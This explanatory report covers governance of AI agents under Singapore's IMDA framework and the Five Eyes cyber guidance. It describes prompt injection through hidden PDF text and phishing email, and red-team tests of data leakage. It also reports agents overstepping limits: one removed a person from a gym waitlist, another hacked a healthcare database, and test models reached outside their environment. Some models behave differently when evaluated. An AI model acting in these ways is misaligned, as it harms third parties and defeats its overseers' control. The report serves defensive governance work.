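# Governance frameworks for AI agents: human oversight, logging, multi-agent risk and third-party dependence

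## What a deployed AI agent consists of and who supplies its parts

An AI agent is software that uses a language model, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to plan and take actions over several steps towards a goal. Where a chatbot can explain an overdue bill, an agent can look the bill up, correct the record and pay it. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 prominent agents, 24 of which came out or gained major agentic features in 2024 and 2025.

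An organisation that uses an AI agent, called its deployer, has to decide what the agent may do, who checks it and who is responsible if it causes damage. Governments have begun to advise on this. Singapore published a framework for agents in January 2026, and the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) issued joint guidance in May. The European Union's AI Act, a general law on AI, also applies to some agents.

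There is no agreed point at which a chatbot becomes an agent. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, treats the difference as one of degree. A system is more agentic the more complex its goals and environment are, the better it adapts to surprises and the less supervision it needs. This report uses "agentic system" to mean one or more agents together with their tools, memory, controls and logs.

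### The parts of an invoice agent

Suppose a furniture maker runs an agent that handles supplier invoices. When an invoice arrives by email as a PDF, the agent reads it, finds the matching purchase order, checks the warehouse record to see whether the goods arrived, enters the invoice in the accounts and schedules the payment. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes eight components of such a system.

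The agent's model is a language model that reads the invoice and works out what to do next. Its instructions are ordinary text, usually a "system prompt" that the model receives first. Here, the instructions are to match every invoice to an order and to ask the accounts team about any difference in price. Memory holds information for later use, such as the fact that this supplier always bills in two parts. Planning is the model's ability to set out the steps a task needs.

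Tools are the functions through which the agent reads data or acts. Here they search the mailbox, query the purchase orders, write to the accounts and create payments. The model itself only produces text. When that text is a tool call, the surrounding software runs the call and adds the result to the model's next input. This cycle repeats until the task ends or something stops it. Protocols standardise these exchanges. Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a program called an MCP server offers tools to any agent that supports the standard. The Agent2Agent protocol standardises communication between agents. Staufer and colleagues found MCP support in 20 of the 30 products they examined and Agent2Agent support in six.

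The two remaining components are controls and logging. Controls include access controls (which data and tools the agent can reach), guardrails (automatic checks on its behaviour) and human approvals. At an approval checkpoint, the agent must stop until a person approves its next action. Logging records what the agent did, and the linked record of every model call, tool call and approval in one task is called the task's trace.

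A control's reliability depends partly on where it sits. The furniture maker could write "never pay more than €10,000" into the agent's instructions, but this prompt-layer control works only as long as the model follows it. The firm could instead use a structural control by building the limit into the payment tool, which would then reject larger sums whatever the model produces. IMDA favours structural controls, especially for higher-risk actions, but accepts that some risks, such as harmful content, take too many forms for fixed rules to cover and may need a model to detect them.

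One reason for that preference is prompt injection, in which an agent reads content containing hidden instructions and may follow them as if its user had given them. The model receives the firm's instructions and the supplier's PDF as one stream of text and cannot reliably tell commands from data. A fraudster could therefore add a line in tiny print to the PDF telling the agent to send the payment to a new account. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), the joint Five Eyes guidance, describes a phishing email that leads an email-monitoring agent to download malware. Web pages and tool results can also carry such instructions.

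### Action-space and autonomy

An agent's action-space is the range of actions its tools and permissions allow. It grows as the agent moves from a sealed test environment to the firm's internal systems and then to outside services, and again when the agent can change data as well as read it. Agents that operate a computer and browser directly have the widest action-space, since they can click and type wherever a person could.

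Autonomy is the extent to which the agent decides for itself how to reach its goal. It depends on the instructions, which may prescribe every step or let the agent choose its own, and on how much a person takes part. IMDA credits the distinction to the World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2025).

An agent's capability and its autonomy can vary separately. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) gives the example of an agent whose only tool is a calculator but which runs all day in the background without supervision. This agent has little capability but high autonomy. Another agent might have many tools and still ask its user before it acts. The paper concludes that autonomy is a design decision that developers can make independently of the model's capability. Deployers can therefore adopt a more capable model without supervising it less.

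Limiting the action-space follows the principle of least privilege, which is to give an agent only the access its task needs. The invoice agent needs access to one mailbox, not every mailbox in the company. It needs to read suppliers' bank details but not to change them, and if the payment tool accepts only the account on file, the fraudster's tiny print has no effect. But least privilege would not stop a false invoice that matches a real order, because the firm has permitted the agent to pay matched invoices.

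IMDA describes four levels of human involvement.

| Level | What the person does | In the invoice example |
|---|---|---|
| Agent proposes, human operates | Reviews and approves every action | A clerk confirms each match, entry and payment |
| Agent and human collaborate | Approves significant steps; can pause the agent or take over at any time | The clerk approves entries and payments, and takes over disputed invoices |
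| Agent operates, human approves | Approves only critical steps, or steps in after failures | The clerk sees payments above €10,000 and invoices without a match |
| Agent operates, human observes | Approves nothing in advance; may audit afterwards | An auditor samples last month's payments |

IMDA's scale draws on the five user roles that Feng, McDonald and Zhang propose: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. They distinguish a collaborator, who can take over work from the agent, from a consultant, who can only pause the agent and ask for changes. IMDA puts both roles in its second level, so two systems at that level may give their users rather different powers.

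Many business products are towards the bottom of the table. Staufer and colleagues found that people configure enterprise agents closely at the design stage, but that six of the products could then run without human involvement when triggered by an event such as a new email. HubSpot's agent builder requires approval by default, but agents with automatic triggers can work in the background without it. An invoice agent that starts whenever a bill arrives would fit this pattern.

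A person at a checkpoint may not review an agent's work carefully because of automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system too much, especially after it has worked well. A clerk who has approved 400 correct payments in a row will probably read the next one less carefully, even though the firm's procedures will still list a human approval.

### Several agents at work

A firm may divide a task among several agents. In a sequential arrangement, each agent passes its output to the next. For example, one agent reads an invoice, another matches it to the order, and a third prepares the payment. In a supervisor arrangement, one agent coordinates specialist agents and calls them much as it would call a tool. In a swarm, agents work at the same time and hand tasks to one another as needed, which may suit an open-ended job such as investigating a disputed bill.

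Dividing work among agents helps with least privilege, since the agent that reads strangers' PDFs need not be the one that can make payments. But each agent relies on what the others pass on, so an error in one step or agent can spread and grow in later ones, which is called a cascading failure. In IMDA's example, a made-up inventory figure leads later steps to order far too much or far too little stock.

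### Who supplies the parts

Few deployers make all of this themselves. IMDA sets out a chain of six roles, and the invoice agent could involve a different company in each:

- The model developer trains the language model.
- The platform provider supplies the environment for building and running agents.
- The system provider, or app developer, assembles the invoice agent.
- Tool providers offer the connections to the bank and the accounting software, perhaps as MCP servers.
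- The deployer is the furniture maker.
- The end user is the clerk.

A third-party component is any model, tool, connector, add-on or agent that comes from someone other than the deployer.

One organisation can hold several of these roles. If the furniture maker's own engineers built the agent, the firm would be both system provider and deployer. Shavit and colleagues use the term "system deployer" for whoever builds and operates the system around the model. In their example of a scheduling assistant built on OpenAI's services, OpenAI developed the model and also shared the system deployer role with the company that wrote the app, because OpenAI ran the infrastructure that connected the model to tools. From here on, "deployer" has IMDA's meaning, which is the organisation that puts the finished agent to use.

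Shavit and colleagues also show why the chain makes blame hard to place, since each party can blame another. In their example, a user outside Japan asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake, and the agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. The model developer could have made the model more reliable, the system deployer could have required approval for purchases, the user could have chosen not to delegate them, and the airline could have insisted on human consent. They argue that at least one person or legal entity must be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm. IMDA holds that deployers remain accountable for what their agents do.

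That accountability covers parts the deployer cannot examine, and the model is usually the largest of these. Nearly all the products in the Index run on the GPT, Claude or Gemini model families. A customer who builds an agent on a commercial platform cannot inspect how the underlying model behaves, and the platform company cannot foresee every use. Deployers often cannot see how an outside agent stores and uses data, and the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners warn that tools may take actions that the system's own monitoring does not cover.

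Published documents supply little of the missing information. Staufer and colleagues found no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 products, and no information on testing by outsiders for 23. They used only public information up to the end of 2025, so a large customer may learn more under contract, though a small firm probably will not. IMDA advises asking suppliers for disclosures and for technical features such as logs of tool calls. Where these are missing, it advises looking for another product or narrowing the agent's job, for instance by keeping sensitive data away from it.

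Suppliers also change their parts. A new model version can alter how the invoice agent reads a bill even if the furniture maker has changed nothing. A change review checks a changed model, prompt, tool or permission before it goes into use, and a deployer can run one only if it learns of the change in time.

### Guidance, standards, supervision and law

Rules for AI agents differ in how binding they are. Voluntary guidance, for example, can only recommend that a firm log every payment its agent makes. Singapore's framework and the Five Eyes guidance are both voluntary, so a firm faces no penalty merely for ignoring them.

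Technical standards, such as ISO/IEC 27001 on information security and ISO/IEC 42001 on AI management, turn practices into requirements that an auditor can check. Standards bind a firm when a contract or law requires them, and business customers often demand them. In the Index, only five products had no documented compliance standard, while ten had no documented safety framework. Certification to such standards mostly covers how a company manages security and data, and gives much less assurance about how a particular agent behaves.

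In a supervisor's expectation, an authority that oversees a sector, such as a banking regulator, explains how it thinks firms should meet their existing duties. If the furniture maker were a bank, its supervisor could ask to see the payment log, and a poor answer could lead to an inspection, or to enforcement if the bank had broken an underlying rule. A law goes furthest, because it can make the log compulsory and set a fine for not keeping it.

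Measures can move from one category to another. Shavit and colleagues distinguish their "baseline best practices" from the legal standard of care, the conduct that courts expect of a prudent party, but add that the practices could provide a foundation for it. *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026), the law firm Crowell's client note on the Five Eyes guidance, tells organisations to expect growing compliance demands and to keep records of how they reduced risk. The forecast is plausible, though it comes from a firm that sells compliance advice.

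### From OpenAI's paper to government frameworks

The 2023 paper listed seven practices: check that the agent suits the task, limit the actions it can take and require approval, set its default behaviour, make its activity legible, monitor it automatically, make its actions attributable, and keep the ability to interrupt it. Shavit and colleagues presented these as a first set and raised open questions about each. OpenAI offered research grants of $10,000 to $100,000 alongside the paper.

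*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguished systems that act in the world from those that only aid human decisions or produce outputs. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Lazar, Chan and colleagues, May 2025) called for protocols and systems outside the agent to shape how agents deal with institutions and with one another. By November 2025, the World Economic Forum was reporting that 82% of executives planned to adopt agents within one to three years, and that most organisations were unsure how to govern them.

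Governments took up the subject in 2026, with Singapore publishing the first version of its framework in January and the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners publishing guidance on 1 May. OpenAI's seven practices already included much of what they recommend, such as narrow permissions, human approval, monitoring and a way to stop the agent. Singapore revised its framework on 20 May after comments from more than 60 companies, adding material on third-party products, automation bias and change management.

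## Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI

Josephine Teo, Singapore's Minister for Digital Development and Information, announced the framework at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 22 January 2026. It builds on a general AI framework that Singapore introduced in 2020. Her ministry (MDDI) described it in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) as the first in the world to give companies a comprehensive guide to deploying agents. The framework is meant for firms that build or buy agents.

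The framework is voluntary, but existing law applies to the firms that use it. Three months before the launch, MDDI (2025) told Parliament that many risks from agents were extensions of existing ones, and that laws such as the Personal Data Protection Act already covered many AI risks. A firm whose invoice-processing agent leaked personal data could therefore breach that Act.

### Changes between versions 1.0 and 1.5

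Version 1.5 came out on 20 May 2026, and IMDA updated it on 5 June. It has 53 pages, up from 27 in version 1.0. Much of the new material came from the companies that commented, and it deals largely with parts of a system that the deployer does not control and with events after an agent is deployed.

The May version adds system complexity and the use of third-party agents to the list of factors that make a failure more likely, bringing the total from three to five. In January, IMDA covered the risks of several agents working together in two short points. The May version has a separate section on them, which includes miscoordination, conflict and collusion between agents, as well as "agent sprawl", where a firm creates more agents than anyone keeps track of. It also adds advice on choosing between structural and prompt-layer controls, and covers change management, tamper-proof logs and measurements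 of how human reviewers behave, which version 1.0 did not.

Version 1.0 contained no case studies, only an invitation to submit them. Version 1.5 has fifteen, mostly from companies.

The May 2026 version seems to be the latest. In late August, the *Resource Library*, an online catalogue from IMDA's subsidiary AI Verify Foundation, still listed May 2026 as the date of the last update.

### Assessing and limiting risk

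IMDA's framework has four dimensions: assess and limit risks before deployment, make people meaningfully accountable, put technical controls and processes in place, and enable end users to act responsibly. A firm should revisit the earlier dimensions when something goes wrong in a later one.

The first dimension begins with whether an agent suits the job, since ordinary software with fixed steps may do it better. IMDA treats risk as a function of the impact and likelihood of a failure, and lists five factors for each.

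| Factor | Raises | Higher-risk example | Lower-risk example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain and use case | Impact | Executes financial transactions | Summarises internal meetings |
| Access to sensitive data | Impact | Needs customers' personal data, especially if it has lasting memory | Sees only public information |
| Access to external systems | Impact | Sends data to outside services | Uses only internal or sealed-off tools |
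| Scope of actions | Impact | Can change a database or operate a whole computer | Can only read, with a few set tools |
| Reversibility | Impact | Emails people outside the firm | Schedules meetings |
| Autonomy | Likelihood | Chooses every step itself | Follows a set procedure |
| Task complexity | Likelihood | Applies a subtle data-sharing policy | Extracts action points from a transcript |
| Exposure to external systems | Likelihood | Reads the open web | Reads a knowledge base that trusted staff maintain |
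| Outside provider or operator (new in 1.5) | Likelihood | A vendor's agent with little transparency | An agent the firm built and maintains |
| System complexity (new in 1.5) | Likelihood | Several agents that decide together and hand over work | One agent following a sequence |

External systems appear twice because they create two problems. An agent can do damage outside the firm by leaking data or flooding another company's service with requests. Outside content can also carry a prompt injection to the agent, which makes a failure more likely.

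System complexity counts towards likelihood because it adds ways for things to go wrong. A mistaken payment of €8,000 costs the furniture maker the same amount whether one agent or five took part in it. But if each step in a task has an independent 1% chance of going wrong, and nothing catches the errors, a task with twenty steps fails about 18% of the time. This is only a rough estimate, because real errors are rarely independent and agents that respond to one another can produce behaviour that no single step would.

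An outside operator also raises the likelihood of harm, because the deployer can see and control less of what the agent does and has fewer chances to notice or correct a fault in time. The amount at stake in each payment stays the same.

Two of the factors the table lists under likelihood also affect impact. IMDA notes that complexity can compound negative effects, and a fault that a vendor's secrecy hides for a month will usually do more damage than one found on the first day. A firm that scored these two factors only for likelihood could underestimate its risk. IMDA gives no weights or formula for combining the ten factors, so two careful firms could score the same agent differently.

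IMDA recommends threat modelling to make the assessment more concrete. This means working out the specific steps an attacker might take. One useful technique is taint tracing, where the firm maps every route untrusted data can take through the system. In the invoice example, the firm would follow the text of the supplier's untrusted PDF from the mailbox to the agent that reads it, then to the agent that matches orders, and check whether any of it could reach the payment tool.

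IMDA then advises the firm to limit its agents by giving them access only to the tools and data they need, having them follow a fixed procedure where the task allows one, and keeping a way to take them offline or confine them when they malfunction. Each agent should also have its own identity, tied to a person or department that answers for it. Bank of Singapore, a private bank owned by OCBC, applied several such limits to agents that draft memos on the source of a customer's wealth. The agents extract figures and write and check drafts, but they start only when a set workflow triggers them, and staff review the results and make every decision.

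Some risk will remain after all this. IMDA leaves the deployer to judge whether it is tolerable.

### How Dayos sorted its IT tickets

The framework's most detailed example of risk assessment comes from Dayos, a Singapore-based company that sells automation software. Dayos replaced its ServiceNow system, a commercial product for handling IT requests, with an agent. The agent reads every internal IT ticket, works out how urgent and complex it is, and either resolves it or passes it to a person. According to IMDA, the change took 45 days and saved $121,000 a year in licence fees.

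Before the agent went live, Dayos scored every type of ticket on three questions:

- How bad would it be if the agent got this wrong?
- Can the action be undone?
- Is it realistic for a person to review each step?

The scores put each type of ticket into one of three tiers.

| Tier | Share of tickets | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: low severity, fully reversible | 60% | Password resets, access requests, status inquiries | Resolve the ticket without an engineer; a reviewer audits a sample biweekly |
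| 2: moderate severity, partly reversible | 30% | Changes to the chart of accounts, failed connections between programs | Diagnose the problem and propose a fix; an engineer must approve it |
| 3: high severity, hard to reverse | 10% | Releasing software into live use, security changes, changes to permissions | Nothing; people do the work |

In Tier 1, the agent proposes a solution, and the employee who raised the ticket confirms it or objects, until the ticket is closed. The agent also records how it classified the request and how confident it was, and the reviewer uses these records in the audit.

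For a Tier 2 ticket, such as a broken link between two programs, the agent checks logs, queries the connected systems and writes a summary with the probable cause. An engineer reads the summary and signs off before anything changes. Dayos keeps the agent away from Tier 3 but plans to reconsider some of those actions as safeguards improve.

The method is easy to copy. At the furniture maker, reading an invoice and finding its purchase order would probably belong in Tier 1, because a wrong match does no harm until somebody pays. Making the payment belongs in at least Tier 2, because the money is hard to recover. One agent can therefore have different levels of autonomy for different actions.

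Some of Dayos's choices are less convincing. The company reasons that Tier 1 errors cause no lasting damage because every action is reversible, but if the agent gave a new password to an impostor, reversing the reset would not recover what the impostor had already read. In Tier 1, the person who makes a request also confirms the agent's proposal, so the confirmation does not protect against dishonest requests. Access requests are in Tier 1 and permission changes are in Tier 3, although granting an access request normally changes someone's permissions. The case study does not explain where Dayos draws the line. It also omits the scoring scale, the cut-offs between tiers and the number of tickets the agent has got wrong.

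### Accountability and human approval

In the second dimension, which is about people, IMDA suggests dividing responsibility inside the firm among four groups. Senior leaders decide what agents may be used for, product teams build, test and monitor them, security teams set baseline protections and attack the system to find its weaknesses, and users follow the rules and report problems.

PwC Singapore divides responsibility in a similar way for an agentic system that drafts sections of internal reports. A named "use case owner" is accountable for whether the application is appropriate and properly overseen. A risk team advises on controls, and the people who use the drafts must check them. The developers maintain the system and watch for changes in the underlying model, a task that the supplier and the users might otherwise leave to each other.

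The firm should use its contracts with suppliers to settle who is responsible for security, performance and data protection. If a supplier will not accept terms the firm needs, IMDA advises the firm to reconsider whether the deployment is within its risk tolerance.

IMDA then asks deployers to decide where an agent must stop for approval. It suggests four kinds of approval checkpoint:

- **High-stakes actions**, such as editing sensitive data or making a final decision in a medical or legal matter.
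- **Irreversible actions**, such as deleting data permanently, sending messages or making payments.
- **Unusual behaviour**, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median.
- **Limits that users set**, such as approval for purchases above a certain amount.

A request for approval should be short and make the risk clear, without including long logs. When the agent proposes a plan, the reviewer may need to edit it instead of just accepting or rejecting it. For high-risk actions, the firm can require a written reason for the decision.

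IMDA's advice on payments is not entirely consistent. Its list of irreversible actions includes payments of any size, but its scale of human involvement, described earlier, allows agents at the third level to make payments up to a set amount on their own. The ministry took a stricter position in a written answer to Parliament on 6 May, stating that organisations should not allow high-stakes or irreversible actions without human review (MDDI, 2026). Read literally, this would require a person to review every payment and every outgoing email.

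IMDA warns in both versions of the framework that continuous human oversight of all agent workflows "becomes impractical at scale". It also recognises that constant approval requests can tire reviewers and worsen automation bias, so it asks firms to check whether their reviewers' oversight is effective.

Version 1.0 recommended regular audits of human oversight without explaining how to do them. Version 1.5 suggests measuring how often reviewers reject or change an agent's proposals and how long they take to respond. A very low rejection rate or response time may mean that reviewers are approving requests without reading them. Firms can also look for reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from everyone else's. These figures are warning signs at best, because a low rejection rate could also mean that the agent makes few mistakes.

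Reviewers need enough expertise to judge the agent's work. IMDA gives the example of people who use an agent to write software but cannot tell whether the code is sound. Reviewers should also know how the agent commonly fails. X0PA, which sells recruitment software, teaches recruiters that its agents may misread unusual careers and be less reliable about candidates with little recorded history.

The system should refuse an action by default if no reviewer is available or if the firm has no approval policy for that kind of action. For example, the invoice agent's payments would wait while the only authorised clerk is on holiday. The delay may annoy suppliers, but it prevents payments from going out without approval.

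### Technical controls

The third dimension contains most of the engineering advice. IMDA prefers structural controls partly for reliability and partly because prompt instructions tend to vary between users, whereas a limit in a payment tool applies equally to everyone. If an agent has to follow a sequence of steps, the firm should build it into the software instead of describing it in the prompt. Where a firm has to rely on weaker limits, it should add monitoring or human review.

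Some controls have to work while the agent is running. A rate limit, for instance, stops an agent from calling a tool too many times. Firms can also block all MCP servers except those on a trusted list, and use the MCP connection to filter sensitive data and log traffic. When several agents work together, IMDA advises firms to have them exchange structured messages with set fields instead of free text, and share as little memory as possible. If an agent can send only an invoice number, a supplier and an amount, it is harder for a fraudster's hidden instructions to reach other agents.

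Cyber Sierra's case study shows how a firm might choose its controls. The company built a system that fills in security questionnaires, and early versions kept citing expired documents. The developers organised the source documents by version, expiry date and topic so that the system would retrieve only current ones, which was more dependable than telling the agent to be careful. They also added checks on each answer, and the system stops if an answer still fails after three attempts.

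Stability Solutions runs 26 internal agents with wide access to company information. For its first public-facing agent, it prepared a restricted dataset, and employees read outsiders' messages before the agent receives them. Screening every message by hand probably suits a demonstration better than a busy service, and the company expects to stop doing so as the agent improves. The internal agents' wide access also calls for some caution because it goes against the principle of least privilege.

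### Testing and rollout

Ordinary chatbot tests check the answer, but IMDA wants tests of agents to also check whether the agent completed the task, followed company policy, asked for approval when it should have, and called the right tools with the right inputs in the right order. It says testers should also introduce errors and unusual cases. Because the same agent may behave differently on two identical runs, it recommends repeating the tests and varying the inputs slightly.

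The steps an agent takes matter as well as the result. *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* (Chee, 2026) describes an agent in Australia that was asked to book a gym class. It found a weakness in the booking system and removed another person from the waiting list. The agent could have passed a test that checked only whether it made the booking.

IMDA recommends testing agents individually and together, because agents that work well alone may compete or mislead one another, and a compromised agent may affect the rest. In the invoice system, testers could check that the matching agent finds the correct order. They could then give the reading agent a PDF with hidden instructions and see whether its output changes what the matching and payment agents do. The test environment should closely resemble the real one, but it should not let an unproven agent make real payments.

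Two case studies describe tests. City Developments Limited, a property company, wanted to know whether its internal system would reveal data to staff who were not authorised to see it. The consultancy Knovel used seven accounts with different access rights and asked increasingly indirect questions, such as a request for a hotel's quarterly revenue from an account limited to property data. It compared the answers with those given to authorised accounts. It also gave the system partly correct versions of its hidden instructions to see whether it would complete them. The framework describes the method, but the results are in a separate report.

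The other involved Google and three Singapore agencies, which tested agents that operate a computer as a person would. One of these agents helped people apply for social assistance. In a significant number of cases, it included personal details that the application did not need. Records of its reasoning suggested that it sometimes treated the details as relevant, or treated everything it had received as required. In another test, a malicious chatbot told an agent to visit arbitrary web addresses, and in some instances the agent did so.

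The reasoning records helped identify the problem, but IMDA warns elsewhere that a model's written reasoning may not faithfully explain its actions. Testers should therefore treat such records as clues and compare them with what the agent did.

In October 2026, IMDA released a starter kit for testing agents. It covers identifying risks, designing tests, analysing logs and checking whether safeguards work. The kit fills a gap in the framework, which had advised firms to test agents but gave little guidance on how. More than 20 companies that deploy or test agents contributed to the kit, according to Chee. IMDA also named the first five companies accredited to test AI systems for others.

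After testing, firms should introduce an agent gradually. They can begin with trained users, a few trusted tools or less important systems. GovTech, the government's technology agency, gave coding agents to its own developers before offering them to other agencies.

### Monitoring and logs

Tests cannot cover every situation, so IMDA recommends continuous monitoring. Agents can produce more log entries than people can read, so a firm has to decide which events need attention. IMDA suggests prioritizing risky actions such as payments and changes to databases.

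A fixed rule might trigger an alert when an agent tries to open a forbidden file or makes too many tool calls within a certain time. Statistical methods can detect unusual patterns, and agents can monitor other agents. The firm should decide in advance how to respond to each alert. A minor one can wait for a scheduled review, while a serious one might halt the agent until someone has looked at it. For a catastrophic failure, the firm needs a way to shut the agent down and another way to do the work.

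IMDA leaves the deployer to set all the thresholds. The framework gives no starting values, and its only guidance on finding them is general advice to monitor and adjust. The furniture maker, for example, might halt its agent after three attempts to pay an account that is not on file, or after the agent schedules twice the usual number of payments in an hour.

Version 1.5 also calls for immutable logs, so that nobody can delete the record of an agent's failures. This protects the evidence from an employee who wants to hide a mistake and from an agent with access to its own logs. IMDA does not specify how long firms should keep the records, or how firms subject to data protection law should reconcile permanent logs with protecting any personal data in them.

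### Reviewing changes

In a system of connected agents, a small modification to one can have large effects on the others. IMDA therefore advises firms to define in advance what will trigger a change review. It gives four types of trigger:

- **Technical:** a new model or a modified tool.
- **Environmental:** a change in the business or in what the agent works on.
- **Performance:** strange behaviour or worse results.
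- **Regulatory:** a new compliance requirement.

The depth of the review depends on the risk. Minor changes, such as prompt refinements, may need only a light review. Material changes, such as a model update or greater autonomy, may need a full governance review. Critical changes that affect high-stakes decisions may require the firm to repeat its risk assessment immediately.

The triggers are broader than in an ordinary software process, which mostly starts when a programmer changes the code. If the furniture maker began buying timber from abroad, its invoice agent would have to handle new currencies and tax rules even though nobody had changed the software. IMDA's environmental trigger would cover this.

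Treating prompt refinements as minor is harder to defend, because when a firm has put a spending limit in the prompt, an edit can weaken that control. A safer rule would classify changes by what they could affect, so that any edit that could weaken the spending limit gets a full review, however few words it changes.

### End users

The fourth dimension distinguishes people who deal with an agent, such as customers, from employees who use one in their work. IMDA advises firms to tell both groups what the agent can do, how it uses their data and whom to contact when something goes wrong. Firms should tell people that they are dealing with an agent in the conversation itself, not only in separate documents. Workday, which sells software for managing staff and finances, gives users factsheets that list what its recruitment agent can and cannot do. For example, the agent cannot make hiring decisions.

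Employees also need training. IMDA raises the longer-term problem that agents tend to take over the simple tasks from which new staff learn the job. If the furniture maker's clerks never match invoices themselves, they may become worse at spotting false ones, and the firm may be unable to pay its suppliers when the agent fails. Version 1.5 describes this as a risk to business continuity and recommends that firms identify the core skills of each job and have staff keep practising them. This practice takes paid time, which reduces the savings from the agent.

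### The case for flexible guidance

The framework's main weakness is that a firm can follow it without meeting any particular standard. It sets no maximum error rate, minimum review time or required audit frequency, and IMDA does not say how much risk is too much. Although the framework offers plenty of useful advice to a careful deployer, a firm could write down generous limits, approve its own assessment and still say it follows the framework.

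The evidence behind the advice is also limited. Most of the case studies are companies' own accounts, and IMDA had asked for examples of good practice, so failed deployments were unlikely to appear. Several companies report savings, including Cyber Sierra, which says its system cut a task from more than 100 hours to 15 minutes. But none of the fifteen case studies gives an error rate or compares a recommended control with an alternative, so they show that firms can put the advice into practice but not how much harm it prevents.

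Many of the organisations involved have several roles. PwC Singapore and Knovel appear in case studies and are among the first five accredited testers. Resaro is also one of those testers, and its co-chief executive praised the framework in MDDI's launch statement. This overlap leaves few independent voices, although it is natural in a small industry and the organisations' experience probably improved the guidance. Two law firms that wrote about the framework, Baker McKenzie and Mayer Brown, mostly described it. Baker McKenzie wrote that it "requires" human oversight mechanisms, although nothing in it is compulsory, and urged firms to align their controls with it immediately.

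Members of Parliament have been more critical. In May 2026 Sylvia Lim asked what would lead the government to turn the framework into enforceable standards for high-risk sectors. MDDI named no trigger and replied that uses of agents and the safeguards for them were still evolving. In July Alex Yeo asked which risk thresholds would justify regulating an AI system. MDDI (2026) answered that the decision would depend on how firms used the technology, what kind of harm was involved and whether existing measures worked. In August Cai Yinzhou asked what standard of care applied to firms whose agents act without human review of each decision. MDDI (2026) referred to the framework's general principles and to the July answer.

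The government has a reasonable case for keeping the framework voluntary. A payment limit that suits a furniture maker would be useless to a bank, so a single legal limit would be wrong for most firms. The technology also changes quickly, and IMDA revised its guidance after four months, which would be very fast for a statute. Existing laws already cover many harms, and MDDI points out that voluntary guidelines give regulators useful feedback before they decide on policy. It also cites a law against manipulated content of election candidates as proof that it will legislate where existing measures fall short. Mayer Brown's *AI Regulation In Singapore And Hong Kong* (2026) finds concrete expectations taking shape in both places without a comprehensive AI law.

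This is a good argument against universal thresholds, but it is not a reason for firms to keep their own thresholds private. IMDA could ask deployers to publish the limits they chose, how often reviewers intervened and how many errors got through. Firms could still choose their own limits, and IMDA could base the framework's next version on better evidence. Companies may not want to disclose failures, and attackers could exploit some of the details, but confidential reporting to a regulator would avoid much of both problems.

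Pressure for stronger rules grew in the autumn, after an OpenAI agent hacked into an Australian healthcare database. On 6 October Teo said the government was studying stronger safeguards for high-risk uses, according to CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses* (2026). The next day Senior Minister of State Tan Kiat How told Parliament that the government was "reviewing how to adapt and strengthen these frameworks", according to Elysia Tan's *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards* (2026). MDDI had used the same words a year earlier, before the framework existed.

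Binding rules may come first in particular sectors. The Monetary Authority of Singapore, which supervises the country's banks, intends to consult the financial sector in 2027 on further guidance for agents. It is also working with banks and AI companies on a system to verify an agent's authority before a transaction goes through, according to AsiaOne's *Who answers for AI agents?* (2026). In November the MP Tin Pei Ling proposed a national registry where anyone dealing with an agent could check who is behind it. The government supported the aim but has not decided whether Singapore needs a registry.

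## The Five Eyes cyber agencies' guidance on adopting agents

The Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* with its counterparts in Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom and two American agencies, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the National Security Agency. The six agencies published it on 1 May 2026 for governments, industry and operators of critical infrastructure. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security published a web edition, *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), in July.

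The six agencies concentrate on security, whereas Singapore's framework covers the general management of agents, including staff training and what to tell customers. The agencies regard AI agents as IT systems that face many of the usual threats, and want firms to protect them within existing security programmes instead of setting up a separate discipline for AI.

### Low-risk tasks only

The agencies' main advice is stricter than Singapore's. They write that "organisations should only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks", and that no agent should get broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. They also advise firms that want to automate a repetitive task to consider dropping it or finding a simpler solution. Until security practices, testing methods and standards mature, the agencies put reversibility and limiting damage ahead of efficiency.

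The agencies do not define "low-risk". They ask firms to classify an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, but give no cut-offs. On a strict reading, the furniture maker's agent could not make payments, and perhaps could not even read invoices, since these contain suppliers' bank details. Yet many of the recommendations cover actions that are plainly not low-risk, such as resetting systems or deleting critical records, which the agencies want a person to approve. They also recommend a phased rollout in which an agent's access and autonomy grow. A firm could therefore read the advice on low-risk use as a fixed limit or as a starting point.

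Later Australian statements support the second reading. In June the Digital Transformation Agency (2026) published an addendum to the Australian government's technical standard for AI, to help public bodies deploy more autonomous systems while keeping human oversight. In July the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026), the intelligence agency that includes the Australian Cyber Security Centre, advised organisations to start with lower-risk uses and then expand an agent's autonomy and privileges.

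Singapore's IMDA has no such limit and leaves deployers to judge whether the remaining risk is tolerable.

The best argument for the Five Eyes position is that deployers cannot yet measure this risk well. The agencies warn that test results can change with small differences in wording and may not reflect real conditions, and that some models behave differently during evaluation. Average error rates are also a poor guide to deliberate attacks. Suppose an agent obeys hidden instructions in one of every thousand malicious PDFs. Honest suppliers would never trigger the fault, but a fraudster who sent a thousand such PDFs would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts were independent. A fraudster who learned which wording worked would succeed more often.

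ASD's July statement followed an incident that supports this caution. OpenAI was testing the maximum cyber capability of several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal prototype, when the models accessed Hugging Face, a platform that AI researchers use to share their work. The incident shows that an agent can act outside the environment its operators expect it to stay in. Because the test was designed to bring out hacking skills, it cannot be used to estimate how often an office agent would do something similar.

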